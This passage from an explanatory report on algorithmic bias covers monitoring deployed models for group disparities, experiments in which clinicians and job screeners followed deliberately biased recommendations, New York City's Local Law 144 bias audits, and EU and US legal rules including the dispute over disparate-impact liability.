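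Li and colleagues propose models that go further than retrieval and would adjust to a new setting without retraining. Such a model might classify a tumour from microscope images when they exist, or from laboratory results and notes when they don't. A supervising program might send each question to a specialised model, and the answer might change with the equipment available or the reader's medical knowledge.

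Parts of this system already exist, including retrieval and models that route questions to specialised components. The complete system is a proposal, and Li and colleagues report no experiment with one. They say the aim is to use existing knowledge flexibly rather than acquire more, so the system wouldn't help a model that has never had data on how a disease appears in the local population. A model could also misidentify its setting and apply the wrong adjustment, so a test would have to compare its errors with those of an ordinary model given the same local facts in its prompt.

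### Monitoring after launch

A correction that works at launch can stop working when the patients, the records or the supplier's model change. Roy and colleagues tested an alarm that adds up small increases in the gap between two groups. After each batch of 1,200 patients, it calculates

new total = max(0, old total + current gap − normal gap − 0.005)

and alerts staff when the total passes a limit. Suppose the gap is normally 0.20 and the limit is 0.31. If the gap rises to 0.30, each batch adds 0.095, and the alarm goes off after the fourth batch, or 4,800 patients.

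In 48 simulated runs, the alarm detected 40 of the changes the researchers introduced, after an average of about 3,000 patients, and gave 27 false alarms. A higher limit reduced the false alarms to 11 and the detected changes to 38. The researchers had generated three sets of patients for each disease. All 27 false alarms came from one set and seven of the eight missed changes came from another, so a limit that suits one hospital may not suit another. Each hospital has to set its own limit using data from a period when the model was working normally.

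Small groups are harder to monitor. In another simulation, a test had a 9 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 5 percentage points with 500 patients in each group, and a 73 per cent chance with 8,000. A hospital that finds no significant difference should therefore also report the smallest gap it could have detected. In the simulated data, the 11-point gap between age groups was never significant, but the test could not reliably detect gaps below 33 points.

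The alarm also needs outcomes, which may take a month for hospital readmissions and years for loans. Until they arrive, Asiaee and Aryan's method can estimate each group's error rate from its new base rate *p* and the model's old true and false positive rates:

error rate = p(1 − TPR) + (1 − p)FPR

If a model has a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent, a rise in the base rate from 10 to 30 per cent would increase its error rate from 11 to 13 per cent. Like the base-rate estimate, this estimate of the error rate can be wrong if the model's true and false positive rates have changed, so staff still need to check it against a sample of true outcomes.

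Both methods compare groups chosen in advance. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, instead search for groups that the model serves badly. For each recorded characteristic, such as age, their "unfairness tree" compares how predicted and actual outcomes are spread across it. If patients under 60 account for 30 per cent of predicted deaths but 40 per cent of actual ones, the model may be underestimating their risk. The method splits the patients on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of a mismatch, then repeats the search within each part.

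In simulations with 1,000 patients and no bias, the tree wrongly found a difference about 5 per cent of the time. With a large bias, it found a difference 94 per cent of the time. This large bias meant that patients with two particular characteristics and a true risk of 30 per cent received a prediction of 41 per cent. The tree usually did not detect a small bias. It can work with fewer patients than a comparison of missed cases, partly because every patient provides evidence about calibration, while only ill patients provide evidence about missed illness.

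Neher and Wolfson also applied the method to 30,510 patients from a heart attack trial in the early 1990s. Six models had similar overall accuracy, but the trees found groups for whom the models' predictions were too high or too low. One model underestimated the risk of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for relief and had no history of cardiovascular disease. A hospital that compared only men with women, or old with young, would not have found this group. Many of the patterns reappeared in patients the researchers had set aside, especially after they excluded groups of fewer than 50.

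The method also tries to adjust for the effects of treatment, which can make a correct warning look like a false alarm, as with antibiotics for sepsis. Neher and Wolfson use each patient's characteristics and the treatment received to estimate what would have happened under a standard treatment. This was easier in the trial, which assigned treatments at random. In ordinary care, doctors choose treatments partly for reasons they don't record, so the estimate can be wrong.

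## Human review and outside audits as safeguards

Monitoring can take months to reveal a bias, so many organisations also rely on staff to catch a model's mistakes case by case. In a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, only 21 per cent of companies rejected job applicants without human review. Human review works only if reviewers recognise a biased recommendation and overrule it. To test whether people do this, researchers have given them deliberately biased recommendations.

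### Clinicians with a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

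*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a study in which each clinician diagnosed two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from an ordinary model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia.

About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray that influenced the prediction. American regulators had recommended explanations so that clinicians could check a model's reasoning. The clinicians had a fair chance to do so because the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Without the model, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows changes from that figure in percentage points.

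| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the damage from the biased model. The confidence interval for their benefit is −2.7 to 7.2 points, so they may have done nothing or prevented more than half of the loss. By these figures, a model without heatmaps would do more harm than good if it were biased for more than about one patient in five.

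The study used written cases and measured overall accuracy, not differences between groups of patients. A real bias might also be weaker than the ones the researchers built in, which would make it less damaging but harder to notice.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against being misled by a model's wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

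*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) distinguishes between how well people tell two kinds of case apart and how much evidence they want before saying yes. Experts were better than novices at telling cases apart, but they were just as susceptible to recommendations, which led both groups to say yes on weaker evidence. A hospital that checked only its specialists' accuracy could miss this change.

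The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI.

### People screening job applicants

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied 528 Americans recruited online and collected 1,526 usable shortlists. For each shortlist, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Four were similarly qualified, two of them White and two from another group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was unqualified. Participants who left out the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

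The researchers simulated the recommendations. In the moderate version, the preference for White candidates matched the average preference of three real language models, and the researchers also tested an equal preference in the opposite direction. In the strong version, the simulated model recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table compares how often the recommendations favoured White candidates with how often participants chose more White candidates.

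| Recommendations | Model, high-paid jobs | People, high-paid jobs | Model, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly favour White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Favour neither group | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| None given | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
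| Strongly favour the other group | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants resisted the model's bias only slightly when it was strong, and when it was moderate, their choices did not differ significantly from the model's. In some conditions, the recommendations still influenced participants who called them poor.

The experiment probably overstates how readily a recruiter would reject a better candidate. The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants gave up little by following the model. The participants also weren't selected for experience in recruitment. But real applicants are often closely matched too, and then even a model's slight influence can decide who gets an interview.

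Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect racial groups with words about status. Employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first could lead participants to select 13 per cent more candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes. This is weak evidence for such training, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. For Asian candidates, the main change was that preference for them in low-paid jobs fell by 12.6 per cent.

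### When review helped

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters removed much of a model's gender bias by choosing among its recommendations, but the results were still less fair than when they searched for candidates without them. On a fairness score where higher is better, the model's recommendations alone reached at most 0.699. The score rose to 0.791 after recruiters chose among them, compared with 0.813 for the recruiters' own searches.

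The highest score came from searches that recruiters made after seeing the recommendations, possibly to make up for an unbalanced list. An employer could encourage this by requiring recruiters to look beyond the model's list, which participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues could not do.

The kind of explanation may also matter. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness had a benefit in parole decisions. A heatmap, by contrast, shows only where a model's evidence came from. A trial in medicine would be needed to show whether the benefit carries over.

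*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites research indicating that training in how to use AI may help doctors get more from a language model, though that research concerns the quality of diagnosis, not bias. Reviewers can also fail by rejecting good advice. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* cites a trial of 50 doctors in which a language model did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although the model did better on its own.

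An organisation can measure how much a model influences its reviewers by having them record their decisions on a random tenth of cases before they see the model's recommendations. If, when reviewing job applications, they choose to interview 30 per cent of older applicants when they decide first but 20 per cent when they see the recommendation first, the model is influencing them against older applicants.

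### New York City's audit law

A reviewer sees one case at a time, but a difference of a few percentage points between groups shows up only across hundreds of cases. New York City's Local Law 144 therefore requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws in the world to require an independent bias audit of algorithms.

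New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion. N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026) explains that an employer must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary on its website, and tell candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio:

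impact ratio = selection rate of a group / highest selection rate of any group

Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Suppose a tool selects applicants as follows.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
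| Black women | 100 | 18 | 18% | 0.60 |

A problem appears only when the groups are combined. Women as a whole have a ratio of 0.87 and Black applicants 0.80, so both meet the four-fifths threshold that American agencies use as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 has complied with the audit requirement, though it may face a lawsuit under other laws.

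The city's own enforcement uncovered few problems. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The responsible city department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. State auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

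The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit, according to the Comptroller's press release, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. An outsider can't tell whether a company without a published audit is breaking the law or doesn't use a tool that the law covers. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently and reviewed the bias audits inadequately. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

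### What a selection rate leaves out

Even a perfectly enforced audit of selection rates would miss several kinds of bias. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and a tool selects 30 from each. In group A, 27 of those selected are qualified. In group B, the tool does no better than chance, so only 15 of those selected are qualified. The impact ratio is 1.00, but a qualified applicant has a 54 per cent chance of selection in group A and a 30 per cent chance in group B.

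Many hiring tools score people instead of selecting them. For these tools, the city's rules require comparing the share of each group that scores above the sample's median. If half of each group scores above the median, the ratio is again 1.00. But an employer that interviews only the top 10 per cent might still take 15 of 100 applicants from group A and 5 of 100 from group B, a ratio of 0.33.

The required categories leave out age and disability, which are central to the claims against Workday. Auditors may also exclude groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, and they can't assign applicants to a group if they decline to give their race or sex. Results for the small groups that remain in the audit are unstable. If the highest selection rate is 30 per cent, a group of ten has a ratio of 1.00 when the tool selects three of them and 0.67 when it selects two.

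An audit of the tool alone also doesn't measure what happens once people use it. If a tool shortlists 30 applicants from each of two equally large groups, and recruiters then interview 15 from one and 6 from the other, the ratio of the groups' selection rates is 1.00 for the tool but 0.40 for interviews. Recruiters can also reduce a difference, as did those who made a model's recommendations fairer. An auditor would need the recommendation, the recruiter's decision and the final result for every applicant to find where a difference arose.

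### Legal duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act regulates a system's training data as well as its results. Article 10 requires developers of "high-risk" systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm, and to take steps against them. The data must also reflect the place and setting where the system will be used, to the extent that the system's purpose requires it.

These requirements did not yet apply in December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

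Systems already on the market before those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could keep using an older hiring model indefinitely without meeting the new data rules, though existing discrimination law would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

European privacy law generally restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health, which companies may need to compare groups. Article 4a now makes bias testing easier by letting both developers and users of AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias, if no other data would do and they delete it afterwards. However, the article forbids access by "other parties". Read literally, this could prevent a company from giving the data to an outside auditor.

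Under the Act, high-risk systems must also have human oversight, and overseers should be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, which Wilson's team wrote for Brookings, argues that such rules fall short. The team's experiment supports that criticism, since the recommendations could influence even people who distrusted them.

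### Legal duties in the United States

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers and users to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The state replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect, and dropped the duty, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The new law focuses on disclosure and human review instead.

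Colorado's new law covers technology that materially influences decisions about areas such as jobs, loans and health care. From 1 January 2027, developers must tell the users of their systems about the categories of training data and any known limitations, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). A person who receives an unfavourable decision must get an explanation of the technology's role within 30 days and can ask for "meaningful human review". Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, but people can still sue for discrimination under other laws.

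Enforcement may start later than January. LawFuel reports that a court order has paused it while xAI, the developer of the Grok models, challenges the law. The pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on the company's request to block enforcement.

A federal rule issued in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients. From May 2025, it also required hospitals and other organisations with federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Checking whether a tool uses race would not have revealed the racial bias in the health-cost algorithm, which did not use race as an input.

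Federal agencies have retreated from the theory of disparate impact, under which discrimination can be unlawful even if it is unintentional. In April 2025, the president ordered them to give such cases low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the theory from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. Applicants can still sue employers under the theory, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a law.

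### The dispute over liability without intent

The Supreme Court accepted the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than White ones, and the company had not shown that either measured ability to do the jobs. The Court held that good intentions did not excuse such requirements.

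Supporters of disparate-impact liability argue that it suits machine learning especially well, because a model has no intentions and its developer may not know it is biased. If the law required proof of intent, patients whom the health-cost algorithm passed over would have had little chance of winning in court, since the algorithm predicted costs accurately and the disparity could arise without anyone intending it. Liability also gives companies a reason to test their models, and they are usually the only ones with the data to do so.

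Critics reply that unequal results are not evidence of unfair treatment. The bank's model in the earlier loan example met equalized odds, but its approval rates of 50 and 32 per cent give an impact ratio of 0.64. The approval rates differ only because the share of people who would repay differs between the groups. A bank that feared a lawsuit might approve more people who cannot repay, or stop using a model that was fairer than its staff.

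Critics also worry that organisations will treat people differently by race to equalise outcomes across groups. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done much better than Black ones. The city said it feared a disparate-impact claim, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination.

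The business necessity defence in current employment law is meant to address these objections. Applicants can defeat it by identifying an equally useful alternative. Machine learning makes alternatives easier to find because researchers can retrain a model with other labels or inputs and compare the results.

Whether an alternative model is as useful as the original depends on what it is for. The model that Obermeyer and colleagues trained to predict illness instead of cost was worse for an insurer trying to find its most expensive patients, but better for a hospital trying to help its sickest ones.
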